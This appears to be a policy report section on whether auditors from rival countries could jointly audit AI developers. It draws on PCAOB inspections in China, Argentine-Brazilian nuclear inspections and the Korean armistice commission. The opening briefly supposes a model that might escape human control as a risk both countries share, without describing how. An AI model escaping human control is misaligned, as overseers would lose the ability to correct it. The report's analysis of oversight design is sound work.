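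A Chinese auditor would probably work hard on questions where the two countries' interests conflict. If China suspected that an American developer was training a model to attack Chinese networks, its auditor would not leave that question to an American colleague. But a model that might escape human control would threaten both countries, which makes it more like profits hidden from both tax authorities. Either auditor could protect both countries by finding the problem, so each would again have an incentive to let the other do the work.

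Consent to joint AI audits would be much harder to get. Tax authorities agree to joint audits to avoid expensive disputes, and Dyck and colleagues show that they would never agree if disputes cost them nothing. The American government loses nothing comparable today by keeping Chinese auditors out of American laboratories. It would if, for example, China offered access to its own laboratories in return. Milder rivals, such as the EU and the United States, are closer to the tax case. If each required an audit of the same developer and the auditors reached opposite conclusions, both governments would have a problem that a joint audit might have prevented.

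Tax officials can also settle a disagreement by splitting the disputed income. If one country claims €10 million and the other says the first is entitled to none, €5 million may be a reasonable answer, because a patent often has no single correct royalty. Two auditors of an AI company who disagree about whether a thief could steal its model can't compromise in this way. They could negotiate wording that both would sign, but readers would learn less from it than from two separate opinions.

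Companies might respond to joint AI audits much as the multinational does in the model. If the pair examined only certain AI models or sites, a developer could move its most questionable work to places that only the home auditor checks. The pair might then report fewer problems even though the company was no safer.

The biggest difference is that tax authorities can correct a mistake with money. If a joint audit gives Ireland too much of a company's profit, Ireland can pay some of it back. Germany can also cover Ireland's costs to win its consent to the audit. A Chinese auditor who learned how an American company trains its models could not give that knowledge back, and the American government would probably not accept payment for it. The government would therefore have to decide before the audit what the auditor may see.

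## US inspections of audit firms in China

For more than a decade, China refused to let American inspectors examine how accounting firms audited Chinese companies. The inspectors work for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. They select some of a firm's past audits, check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence, and review the firm's quality controls. The same rules apply to foreign firms that audit US-listed companies, and the PCAOB has inspected them since 2005.

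### From refusal to the threat of delisting

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) restricted American regulators' access to audit documents, citing national security. Executives who shared such documents with foreign regulators risked long prison terms under Chinese law, according to Compliance Week. Audit firms could not obey both governments. *PCAOB International Inspection and Audit Quality* (Song, 2012) describes a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought against Deloitte's Shanghai firm for withholding its papers on Longtop Financial, a Chinese company under investigation for possible fraud. Several European governments also blocked PCAOB inspections at the time, because of conflicts with their laws and concerns about sovereignty.

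China made partial concessions. In 2013 it agreed to exchange audit papers in investigations of suspected violations, but WilmerHale's *PCAOB and China Reach Agreement on Sharing Information* notes that the agreement did not cover routine inspections. A pilot inspection programme began in 2016 but soon stalled because the PCAOB thought China was giving it too little access. By the CSRC's count, China had supplied papers on 14 companies by April 2020. The CSRC also says it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019, according to CCAS's *CHINA-US*.

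The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government prevented the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was obstructing its inspections. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* reports that this finding affected 15 audit firms with more than 160 listed clients worth about $1.5 trillion.

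China began to make concessions within months. In April 2022 the CSRC started passing on documents the PCAOB had requested for its investigations. The same month, it published draft rules that dropped a requirement for Chinese authorities to do most of the on-site work and for foreign regulators to rely on their results. The two sides signed a protocol on 26 August. *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) concludes that the new law likely prompted China to agree, and the timing supports this conclusion.

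This fits Dyck and colleagues' model of joint tax audits, in which an authority consents only if refusing would hurt it enough. Congress made refusing more harmful to China, although a ban would also have hurt Americans who owned the shares.

### Two accounts of the same protocol

The governments did not publish the protocol. Each described it separately, and their descriptions differ on most of the points that matter to an inspector. The table draws on summaries by Davis Polk, the Congressional Research Service and Hogan Lovells (*New audit agreement reached by China and U.S.*).

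| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the audits | The PCAOB alone, without consulting Chinese officials | The two sides discuss plans for inspections beforehand |
| What inspectors see | Complete papers without redactions, though some restricted data, such as personal information, are "view only" | Special procedures apply to sensitive data |
| Who attends interviews | The PCAOB questions audit staff directly | Chinese officials take part and assist |
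| How documents leave | The PCAOB keeps what it needs and may pass it to the SEC | Chinese regulators collect the papers and hand them over, under Chinese data laws |

An American inspector can question a witness directly while a Chinese official sits in the room. According to Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection*, PCAOB investigators can also bring their own stenographers and make an official transcript in English, so they don't depend on Chinese notes of the testimony. But a witness may well speak less freely with a Chinese official listening.

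The regulators' accounts of who selects audits for inspection are harder to reconcile. The PCAOB claimed "sole discretion", while the CSRC said the two would plan the work together. If Chinese officials could influence the selection, they could steer inspectors away from the worst audits, and the agreement's later terms would all matter less.

China could also protect secrets without redacting anything, because a listed company may withhold sensitive information from its own auditor. In a statement reported in CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits* (2022), the CSRC said that audit papers generally contain no state secrets. Chinese rules make listed companies responsible for keeping sensitive information secure, and Hogan Lovells' lawyers warn that some restricted data may therefore never reach the audit firm. An inspector would then see all the audit papers,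 even though the audit itself was incomplete.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November 2022. They inspected eight audits, four at KPMG Huazhen, which is KPMG's firm in mainland China, and four at PwC Hong Kong. A PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that December describes how the inspectors tested whether China would keep its promises.

The PCAOB's inspectors chose the kinds of audits China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. The firms learned which audits the PCAOB had selected only after the governments had signed the protocol. The inspectors started with five audits, then added one from each firm that the firm had worked on for another lead auditor. They chose the eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. This makes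 it unlikely that Chinese officials had settled the list in advance.

The inspectors read thousands of pages on site and had the documents they wanted transferred in two batches, one halfway through the work and one at the end, both on time. According to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection*, China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection. The PCAOB also gave the CSRC a list of witnesses in August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November, as planned.

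On 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access and withdrew its finding of obstruction. China welcomed the decision. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said in a statement carried by CCH that China had complied "at least in 2022". But a week later Congress shortened the period before a trading ban, as Bloomberg's *US Speeds Up Timeline in China Firms Delisting Threat* reported. Two consecutive years of obstruction are now enough to trigger a ban.

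The PCAOB was judging the success of its own negotiation, so it had some reason to be generous. But it also had a credible alternative to declaring success, since another finding of obstruction would have kept the countdown to a trading ban running. The eight audits show that China would open files it had previously kept closed, but not that it would open every file.

### Seven deficient audits out of eight

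In May 2023 the PCAOB published the results. Its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC Hong Kong audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. inspections show unacceptable rates of problems*. Such a deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. Together, the two firms had 40 percent of the market for auditing US-listed companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

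The PCAOB found such deficiencies in 26 percent of the audits it inspected at the American Big Four that year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*. The rate for the eight audits was 88 percent (seven out of eight). If they had been a random sample, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 47 percent to almost 100 percent, and even the low end of that range is well above the American figure.

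The sample was not random, however, because the PCAOB looks for risky audits and in this case chose types of audit that China had withheld. Erica Williams, who chaired the PCAOB, said high rates were "not unexpected" in places it was inspecting for the first time (CNN, 2023). First inspections of audit firms in friendly countries had produced similar results. The high rate is therefore a reason to inspect firms that the PCAOB has never inspected, but not evidence that inspectors from a rival country are especially good at finding faults.

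To test that, researchers would need to know what Chinese inspectors found, or would have found, in the same eight audits. If the Chinese inspectors had reported one deficient audit, the American inspectors would have added a great deal, but if they had reported seven, the main benefit would have been that American investors believed the result.

Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount* describes a second round of inspections in Hong Kong in 2023, covering about a dozen companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi and the games company NetEase.

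The PCAOB also punished firms, including one in a case that looks like a crude form of opinion shopping. Gridsum, a Chinese company, obtained a commitment from the audit firm Shandong Haoxin, then dismissed its existing auditor and hired Haoxin. Haoxin approved the accounts a day later, relying mostly on the previous auditor's draft papers. According to *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*, the PCAOB barred the firm from taking new clients, barred four of its auditors from American audits, and made it pay for an independent monitor. Fines in the case totaled $940,000. A foreign regulator could impose penalties like these because the firm wanted to keep auditing companies listed in the United States.

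### Doubts in Washington and a visit to Shanghai

Some American politicians never accepted the finding of full access. In July 2025 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott wrote to the SEC that the agreement let the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). They did not identify any document that China had withheld from the inspectors, but they pointed out that Chinese law treats information about companies' military ties, state ownership and party influence as secret. This criticism is fair, but it is mostly about what companies may disclose, and better access to audit files would not fix that.

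The agreement also nearly lost its American signatory in 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB. The Senate removed the proposal. Williams warned that the SEC could not take over the PCAOB's agreements with foreign regulators. She said in CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator* that renegotiating them could take years and that China could exploit the uncertainty to avoid scrutiny.

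The SEC then replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. In February 2026 the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the new members, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that the new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

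In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis, the new PCAOB chair, spent four days in China. He watched PCAOB inspections in Shanghai, and in Beijing on 14 October he met Wu Qing, the chair of the CSRC, and Guo Tingting, a vice minister of finance. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls the trip the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. The Shanghai location matters because in 2022 China had required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong, which the Congressional Research Service thought would keep them at a distance.

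The two sides again emphasised different things. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, carried by Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026), the officials discussed continuing their cooperation on audit oversight. The account did not mention Washington's suspicions. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that the American side had repeated that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the visit as an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement under closer scrutiny from Washington.

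American regulators may also threaten the quality of these inspections. The share of deficient audits that the PCAOB found at the American Big Four fell from 20 percent in its 2024 inspections to 8 percent in 2025. The analysis on CLS Blue Sky Blog estimates the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and projects from earlier trends that the rate should have been 14 to 17 percent. Its author suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC has gone easier on the firms, but says this is speculation because the process is secret. If the suspicion is right, Chinese firms might also face weaker inspections, for reasons unrelated to access. Using an inspector from a rival country doesn't remove this risk, because the inspector still depends on its own government.

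### Research on inspections abroad

Because China and some European governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms, researchers could compare auditors that it could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. All of them audited companies listed in the United States.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared auditors open to PCAOB inspection with auditors shielded from it. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before PCAOB inspections began, though there should have been one if the shielded auditors simply came from countries with worse auditing.

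This is better evidence than most of the research on joint audits because two of the three measures are things the auditors did, whereas abnormal accruals also depend heavily on the company. A nervous auditor may warn about healthy companies, so more warnings are not always better, but fewer signs of manipulation also suggest better audits. The main remaining worry is that something else changed in the refusing countries after inspections began. For example, a run of frauds at Chinese companies could widen the gap even if inspections had no effect.

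The first of two comparisons in Song's doctoral dissertation at Temple University covers 2005 to 2010 and includes 402 companies from 21 countries whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. These companies had significantly higher abnormal accruals than clients of auditors in countries that allowed inspections, and investors' valuations of them followed their reported figures less closely. Among companies in financial distress, those whose auditors were shielded from inspection were less likely to receive a warning about their survival.

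The second comparison follows companies before and after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors, using 174 reports on first inspections. Abnormal accruals fell after the inspections. Warnings became more common in one of the two groups of distressed companies that Song examined, but not clearly in the other. Because this comparison follows the same auditors' clients over time, lasting differences between countries are less likely to distort the results, but worldwide changes are more likely to. For example, the financial crisis could have led auditors everywhere to issue more warnings.

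The accounting researcher Nemit Shroff found that companies raised more outside finance and invested more after the PCAOB inspected their auditors. Investors and lenders seem to have valued the added credibility, which gave companies a reason to want inspections. An AI developer might benefit similarly if customers or insurers trusted an audit more because a rival country's inspectors had checked it, but it would have to weigh that benefit against exposing its secrets.

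### Did joint inspections work better?

Song found that the benefits were concentrated in countries where the PCAOB had inspected firms jointly with the local regulator, which is the study's most relevant result for pairing. Joint work could plausibly have caused this, because a local regulator knows the language, the law and the firms, and can keep checking after the PCAOB's inspectors leave. It may also be able to impose penalties that the PCAOB cannot.

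But the benefits were also concentrated in common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, and among clients of the Big Four. Joint inspections require a local regulator able to take part and a government willing to let it. Countries that meet these conditions may also have courts and investors who make auditors take an inspector's criticism seriously.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose inspections reduce abnormal accruals by 10 percent in common-law countries and by 2 percent elsewhere, regardless of who does them. If eight in ten countries with joint inspections have common law, compared with two in ten countries without them, the average reduction is 8.4 percent with joint inspections and 3.6 percent without. Joint inspections would look more than twice as effective even though the local regulators contributed nothing.

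Lamoreaux's results give another reason for doubt, because he found that audits improved where the PCAOB could inspect, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator. In countries without one, the PCAOB had no local regulator to inspect with, so a partner is evidently not necessary. A partner might still help. A fairer test would follow one country as it switched from separate to joint inspections, or compare firms in the same country that the PCAOB inspected alone with those it inspected jointly.

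In any case, these partners were not security rivals. With China, the PCAOB insisted on choosing by itself which audits to inspect, though China said it had offered joint inspections. The PCAOB presumably feared that a Chinese partner with a say in the decisions would use it to protect Chinese companies. If so, the regulator with the most experience of this rivalry decided that joint control would make its inspections worse.

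### Inspecting the auditor instead of the company

The Chinese case shows that a country can gain access to files that a rival government has called too sensitive to share, if the penalty for refusing is severe enough. The United States could impose such a penalty because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. China has no obvious equivalent to use against American AI developers, which do little business there. Washington has more leverage over Chinese developers that want American customers, but less over those that publish their models' weights, because people could keep using copies they downloaded before a ban.

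If only one country could effectively threaten the other, only that country would get to inspect. In its English statement, reposted in Moomoo's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Enter Into Audit Agreement*, the CSRC describes the 2022 agreement as reciprocal and covering inspections by both sides. For AI, both sides would have to carry out inspections in practice, since neither government is likely to open its laboratories while the other's stay closed.

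The case offers no evidence on how auditors from rival countries would work together in a joint audit. PCAOB staff inspect the firms that audit Chinese companies, not the companies themselves, and they sign no report with Chinese officials. The CSRC passes on documents and attends interviews, but neither side has to accept the other's judgement or bear the consequences of its mistakes, so free-riding and deadlock over a shared opinion could not arise.

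An AI agreement could copy this arrangement. An American auditor would examine an American developer, and Chinese inspectors would then check a selection of the auditor's files and interview its staff. American inspectors would check a Chinese auditor's work in the same way. Each government would get evidence about the other's auditors without sending its own auditors into the other's laboratories.

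The threat of inspection could also make the home auditor work harder, as long as it didn't know in advance which files the inspectors would choose. Suppose skipping a check saves the auditor $10,000, and inspectors read one file in four and always notice a missing check. With a penalty of more than $40,000, skipping the check would lose the auditor money on average. The penalty would need to be larger if inspectors sometimes missed the omission, and someone would have to be able to collect it.

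Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than it was in Hong Kong. China was able to say that financial audit papers generally contain no state secrets, but the files of a thorough AI audit would describe security weaknesses and unreleased models. Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence from other developers and would hardly be more willing to show it to Chinese officials. Inspectors might have to accept managed access, in which they check a specific claim without seeing sensitive details. Secrecy and export laws could restrict them further.

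Inspectors who read only the auditor's files would also inherit the auditor's blind spots, such as an unreleased model that the developer never disclosed.

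## Paired inspectors in Argentina, Brazil and Korea

The PCAOB's inspectors in China read auditors' files and interviewed their staff. Arms inspectors from rival sides have gone further and visited the sites themselves. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s. In Korea, officers from countries nominated by the two sides in the war began inspecting ports and railway stations together in 1953 and stopped less than three years later.

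### Neighbours who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil were rivals in nuclear technology. Both learned to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. In the 1980s Brazil's military ran a nuclear programme that it hid from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*.

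The two countries improved relations before they started inspections. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985, and nuclear cooperation grew over the rest of the decade. In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor de Mello, publicly renounced the secret programme. On 18 July 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC.

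The Argentine and Brazilian governments supply the inspectors, and ABACC chooses whom to send on each visit. Most of the inspectors have regular jobs at nuclear institutions in their own countries. ABACC calls its inspections "crossed" because each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, an arrangement meant to keep the results impartial.

Inspectors first go to ABACC for a briefing on the facility. They also collect instruments and metal seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The plant's operator accompanies them throughout the visit. Afterwards they write a report, enter their data in ABACC's database, and return the equipment along with any seals they removed or didn't use.

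Inspections take little of each inspector's time. In 1996 ABACC carried out 159 inspections, which took 626 inspector-days, or about four inspector-days per inspection. ABACC had 98 inspectors in 2025. If the workload is still similar, each inspector spends an average of six or seven days a year on inspections.

The number of organisations involved may be a bigger burden. In *Afternoon Session*, from a workshop held by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, a speaker compared ABACC with Euratom, which inspects nuclear sites in the European Union. The speaker said that Euratom deals directly with plant operators, with no national level in between. Argentina and Brazil kept their national nuclear authorities, so there are four levels: the operator, the state, ABACC and the IAEA. The speaker called this complicated but said that it works.

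The IAEA inspects the same plants under an agreement with the two governments and ABACC. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, calls it the Quadripartite Agreement. ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their visits to avoid repeating work, but each draws its own conclusions. In this report's terms, this is close to a double audit in which the auditors share some measurements. If ABACC were satisfied and the IAEA were not, ABACC could not stop the IAEA from reporting the problem.

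### Hiding the centrifuges at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium from heavier uranium. Brazil wanted to keep the centrifuge design secret, but the IAEA wanted to be sure that nobody would secretly remove uranium from the plant or enrich it beyond the declared level.

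Inspectors can check much of this without seeing a centrifuge, by measuring what enters and leaves the plant:

uranium fed in = enriched product + depleted waste + change in the amount left inside

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and separates it into a product at 4 percent and waste at 0.3 percent. The amounts of total uranium and uranium-235 coming out must equal the amounts going in, so the plant must make about 111 kg of product and 889 kg of waste. If inspectors find only 101 kg of product, about 10 kg is missing.

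This method would not detect an operator who fed in undeclared uranium through a hidden pipe and took the product out through another, because the sums would still balance. Inspectors therefore need to know how the plant's pipes connect, even if they don't need to know how a centrifuge works.

In early 2004, IAEA inspectors arrived at Resende and found parts of the plant and its equipment covered up. Brazilian officials admitted this and argued that Brazil did not have to disclose every detail of the process, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Denies IAEA Full Access to Enrichment Sites*. NTI's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions* points out that Brazil had some support in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections to avoid "hampering the economic and technological development of the parties".

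The timing was bad because the IAEA was struggling to inspect Iran, and governments had recently learned that a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling centrifuge technology. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* describes persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding technology it had obtained abroad, although Brazil's science minister insisted that the plant was entirely Brazilian.

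Both sides compromised in October. The Arms Control Association reported that Brazil agreed to show the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but kept other components behind panels. Three IAEA experts accepted these limits for a one-day visit on 19 October. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that part of their job was to determine whether they could do their work under these limits. Brazil's nuclear commission said the visit would also let them compare the plant with the design information it had sent the IAEA before construction.

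IAEA technicians returned on 16–18 November to verify the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*. On 25 November the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. The IAEA had accepted Brazil's proposal for inspecting the plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

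This is a clear case of managed access. The inspectors tried out the restrictions before the IAEA agreed to them, which helped. An AI company and a foreign auditor could do the same in a short trial on an old model.

Iran Watch argued that the IAEA should not have agreed, because the screen would make it harder, if not impossible, to account for all the enriched uranium, and the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets anyway. The IAEA's experts had at least seen the plant and judged that they could work with the restrictions. But the deal came after months of diplomatic pressure, so their judgement may not have been purely technical.

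ABACC had accepted Brazil's proposed procedures by April, more than seven months before the IAEA came to terms, according to a Brazilian foreign ministry statement published in EBC's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). The ministry was arguing its own case, but someone would probably have noticed if it had invented ABACC's consent. ABACC may have agreed because Argentina knew Brazil's programme well and saw no danger in the panels, or because Argentina also has enrichment plants and stood to benefit from a precedent for hiding equipment. Rivals with the same secrets to protect may be lenient with each other, although supporters of pairing usually expect a rival's inspectors to be strict.

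The uranium at Resende was also unusually easy to check without learning the secret. A few claims about AI might be similarly easy to check, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. But an auditor can hardly judge whether a company protects its model files well without learning how it protects them.

### Four "neutral" countries in Korea

The Korean armistice of 27 July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in reinforcements. They could replace soldiers man for man, up to 35,000 a month, and replace worn-out weapons piece for piece. The inspectors had to check that the replacements were not a cover for a build-up.

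The United Nations Command, the American-led force that fought for South Korea, wanted each side to inspect the other without restrictions. North Korea and China refused. In December 1951 they proposed that countries that had stayed out of the fighting do the inspections, and only at certain ports of entry. The UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, while North Korea and China nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union as neutral, so each side dropped one country. The remaining four countries formed the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a collection of Swiss diplomatic documents about the commission, describes these negotiations.

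The Swiss government was uneasy about the arrangement from the start. In August 1952 its foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, told his colleagues that the Swiss would be the neutrals of the United States and the UN, and so of one side in the war.

The commission had four members, one from each country, and 20 inspection teams. Each team had four officers, two from each pair of countries. Ten teams lived at the ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. All military traffic was supposed to pass through these ports, which included airports and railway stations. The other ten teams were mobile and waited at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line, to investigate violations reported elsewhere.

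In *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, Jonsson (2006) reports that Sweden sent 75 people to the mission, Switzerland sent 96, and Poland and Czechoslovakia sent 300 each because they brought their own supplies and communications. The mission had cost Switzerland almost 5 million francs by the end of 1954.

Even ideal teams would have missed a lot. Sven Grafström, the first head of the Swedish delegation, thought that effective control would take a hundred or so inspection sites instead of the five on each side. Anything that crossed the border away from the existing sites would go uninspected unless someone reported it and the commission sent a mobile team.

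### How the teams got stuck

In the North, the teams could inspect only transports the authorities announced, had to give two hours' notice, and couldn't see original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North's figures exactly. Grafström visited Sinuiju railway station in November 1953 with a party of about 30, including interpreters and liaison officers, and saw many boxes of apples. A Swiss letter of July 1954, summarised in Dodis' *Dossier CH-BAR#E2001E-01#1988/16#2723*, says the teams' work in North Korea bordered on farce.

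The mobile teams could in principle have gone wherever problems arose. Their first job, in August 1953, was to investigate a complaint from the North that the UN Command had obstructed the North's Red Cross workers in three prison camps. The UN side then filed its own complaint about the same camps. In a report that Zala and colleagues reprint, Friedrich Rihner, the first head of the Swiss delegation, wrote that interpreters had to translate each question into several languages and that two of the three teams couldn't agree on a report.

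The commission then argued for days and submitted two opinions. The Poles and Czechoslovaks found the North's complaint fully justified and the South's baseless. The Swedes and Swiss rejected the North's complaint and found the South's justified but minor. The Military Armistice Commission, in which officers of the two warring sides met, noted the report and filed it.

Rihner blamed the Poles and Czechoslovaks and believed his own officers had been impartial. They may have been, but both pairs had sided with whoever nominated them. Zala and colleagues write that the rigid tactics of the Poles and Czechoslovaks forced the Swiss to keep adopting the Swedish position to balance the vote. A member could not judge each case independently, because a single defection would have given the other side a majority.

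In October the UN Command asked for a mobile team to go to Uiju, near the Chinese border, where it believed the North had smuggled in crated fighter aircraft. Mobile teams had to be ready to leave within two hours. The Poles and Czechoslovaks objected, partly because the written request referred to "Communists" instead of using the armies' official names, and the team left two days late.

The inspectors found aircraft at the airfield but no crates. The Swiss member asked for the flight log to establish whether the aircraft had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused to show it. The Czechoslovaks wanted to report that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign that, and the commission reached no common finding. Two days would have been enough to move some crates, but nobody can tell whether this happened.

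The commission's four members formed two fixed blocs, so any proposal that would hurt one side split them evenly, and no one could break the tie. Sending more officers from each country would not have fixed this. Deadlocked cases went up to the Military Armistice Commission, which could also tie because it had five officers from each side. Rihner also noticed that the Poles and Czechoslovaks put off votes on anything important until the next day, and that their radio stations operated almost around the clock. He inferred that they were waiting for instructions.

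The Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission, which dealt with prisoners who did not want to go home, offers a partial test of the voting rule. It had the same four members plus India as chair, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. When two delegations proposed forcing prisoners to listen to officials from their own side, India, Sweden and Switzerland opposed it, forming a majority of the five members. Chinese radio then attacked the three delegates, so the chair's vote could settle a question without persuading the losers. The commission lasted only about six months and had a different job, but it suggests that the even split did real harm in the inspection teams.

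### Spying charges and the end of the teams

Inspections in the South worked better at first, but from April 1954 the UN Command imposed restrictions like the North's and stopped showing inspectors original documents. Fritz Real led the Swiss delegation for much of 1956. In *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (2023), his final report from January 1957, he writes that security measures had gradually brought the teams' work in the southern ports to a standstill, and that the UN Command sometimes offered them a view from a helicopter instead of an inspection on the ground. Real thought this could hardly be reconciled with the armistice. He was preparing to complain when the UN Command ended the inspections.

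James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command whom Jonsson quotes, said the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations often collected intelligence in the South. American officials also accused them of espionage. The delegations had the opportunity, since their job was to watch troops and weapons arrive. But the accusations came from the side that wanted the teams gone, and Real noted that most of the incidents that side cited in 1956 dated from 1953 to the summer of 1955.

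The Poles and Czechoslovaks seem to have seen friendship between inspectors as a security risk, even though it might have made the teams work better. A Polish interpreter defected to the Americans in September 1953, and Rihner heard that the Poles had forbidden their staff to talk privately with Swedes, Swiss or Americans.

The South Korean government wanted the commission abolished. Around New Year 1955 its police chief encouraged the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave "peacefully", because he could not guarantee their safety. *Bericht über die Tätigkeit der Schweizerdelegation in der Neutralen Überwachungskommission* (von Graffenried, 1956) reported more pressure and fierce attacks on the same two delegations from October 1955. Even Sweden and Switzerland thought the work pointless. *Bericht von Minister Carl Stucki über seine Tätigkeit* (Stucki, 1956) concluded that the commission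 could do almost nothing useful, but that Switzerland had little choice except to carry on.

On 31 May 1956 General Robert Gard announced that the UN Command would suspend the inspections in the South. He complained that the North had filed 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while the UN Command had filed 1,969 over the same period. On the evening of 8 June he wrote that the suspension would take effect the next day. The commission met after midnight and recalled every team, in the North as well as the South.

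Gard blamed the North's violations and the obstruction by the Poles and Czechoslovaks. The UN Command also wanted to bring in better weapons, and in January 1955 its commander had proposed abolishing the commission because it hindered his military activities. The State Department's history covers the new weapons and the commission's withdrawal in one chapter, *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission*. In June 1957 the UN Command suspended the ban on new weapons too.

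The commission survived at Panmunjom, where it processed the two sides' reports on troop movements. South Korea came to like it better once it could no longer prevent rearmament. Jonsson thinks its mere presence helped keep the peace, which may be right, but by then it no longer carried out inspections.

### Why one system lasted

The two systems differed in almost everything that might matter.

| | Argentina and Brazil | Korea |
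| --- | --- | --- |
| Relations beforehand | Several years of growing cooperation | A war that had only just stopped |
| Who inspects a site | Inspectors from the other country, and the IAEA | Officers from countries named by both sides, working together |
| Effect of disagreement | The IAEA can still report its own conclusion | No common finding |
| Outside body | The IAEA | None |
| What the host wanted to hide | The design of its centrifuges | The arms and troops that inspectors had come to count |

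The table omits reciprocity because the rules of both systems required it. Korea had five ports in the North and five in the South, with identical teams. Access was still unequal in practice, and when the North restricted the teams at its ports, the South eventually did the same.

A government has reason to stay in a mutual inspection arrangement while it gains more from checking the other side than it loses by opening its own sites. By 1956 the UN Command was learning almost nothing from the North, while the inspectors still interfered with its plans. An AI agreement would therefore need to measure the access each side gives, for example by counting refused requests, and not just require equal numbers of auditors. Reciprocity isn't always necessary, since the threat of delisting got American inspectors into China with little in return. Without such a threat, though, a government that gets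 nothing back has little reason to keep admitting inspectors.

The earlier political settlement is probably the best single explanation. Argentina and Brazil had largely decided to give up the bomb before they sent inspectors, so the inspections reassured each country that the other was keeping a promise both wanted to keep. In Korea, rearming was important to both sides, and inspectors would have had to stop it without the power to compel either side.

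Voting rules matter too, but an even split doesn't always cause deadlock. ABACC's governing commission also has four members, two from each government. But ABACC's staff can schedule an ordinary inspection without a vote, and the visiting team has no one from the host country who could delay it. In Korea, a mobile team needed the supervising commission's agreement before it left, and two of its four officers came from countries that the host's side had nominated.

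This comparison raises a problem for the usual proposal to pair AI auditors, in which a home auditor and a foreign auditor examine an American company together. Such a pair is more like a Korean team than an ABACC one. Following the Argentine-Brazilian model would mean sending only the foreign auditor and having an international body also inspect and reach its own conclusions. If two governments insisted on a mixed pair, they could avoid the worst problems of the Korean teams by agreeing on the inspections in advance and letting each auditor publish independently.

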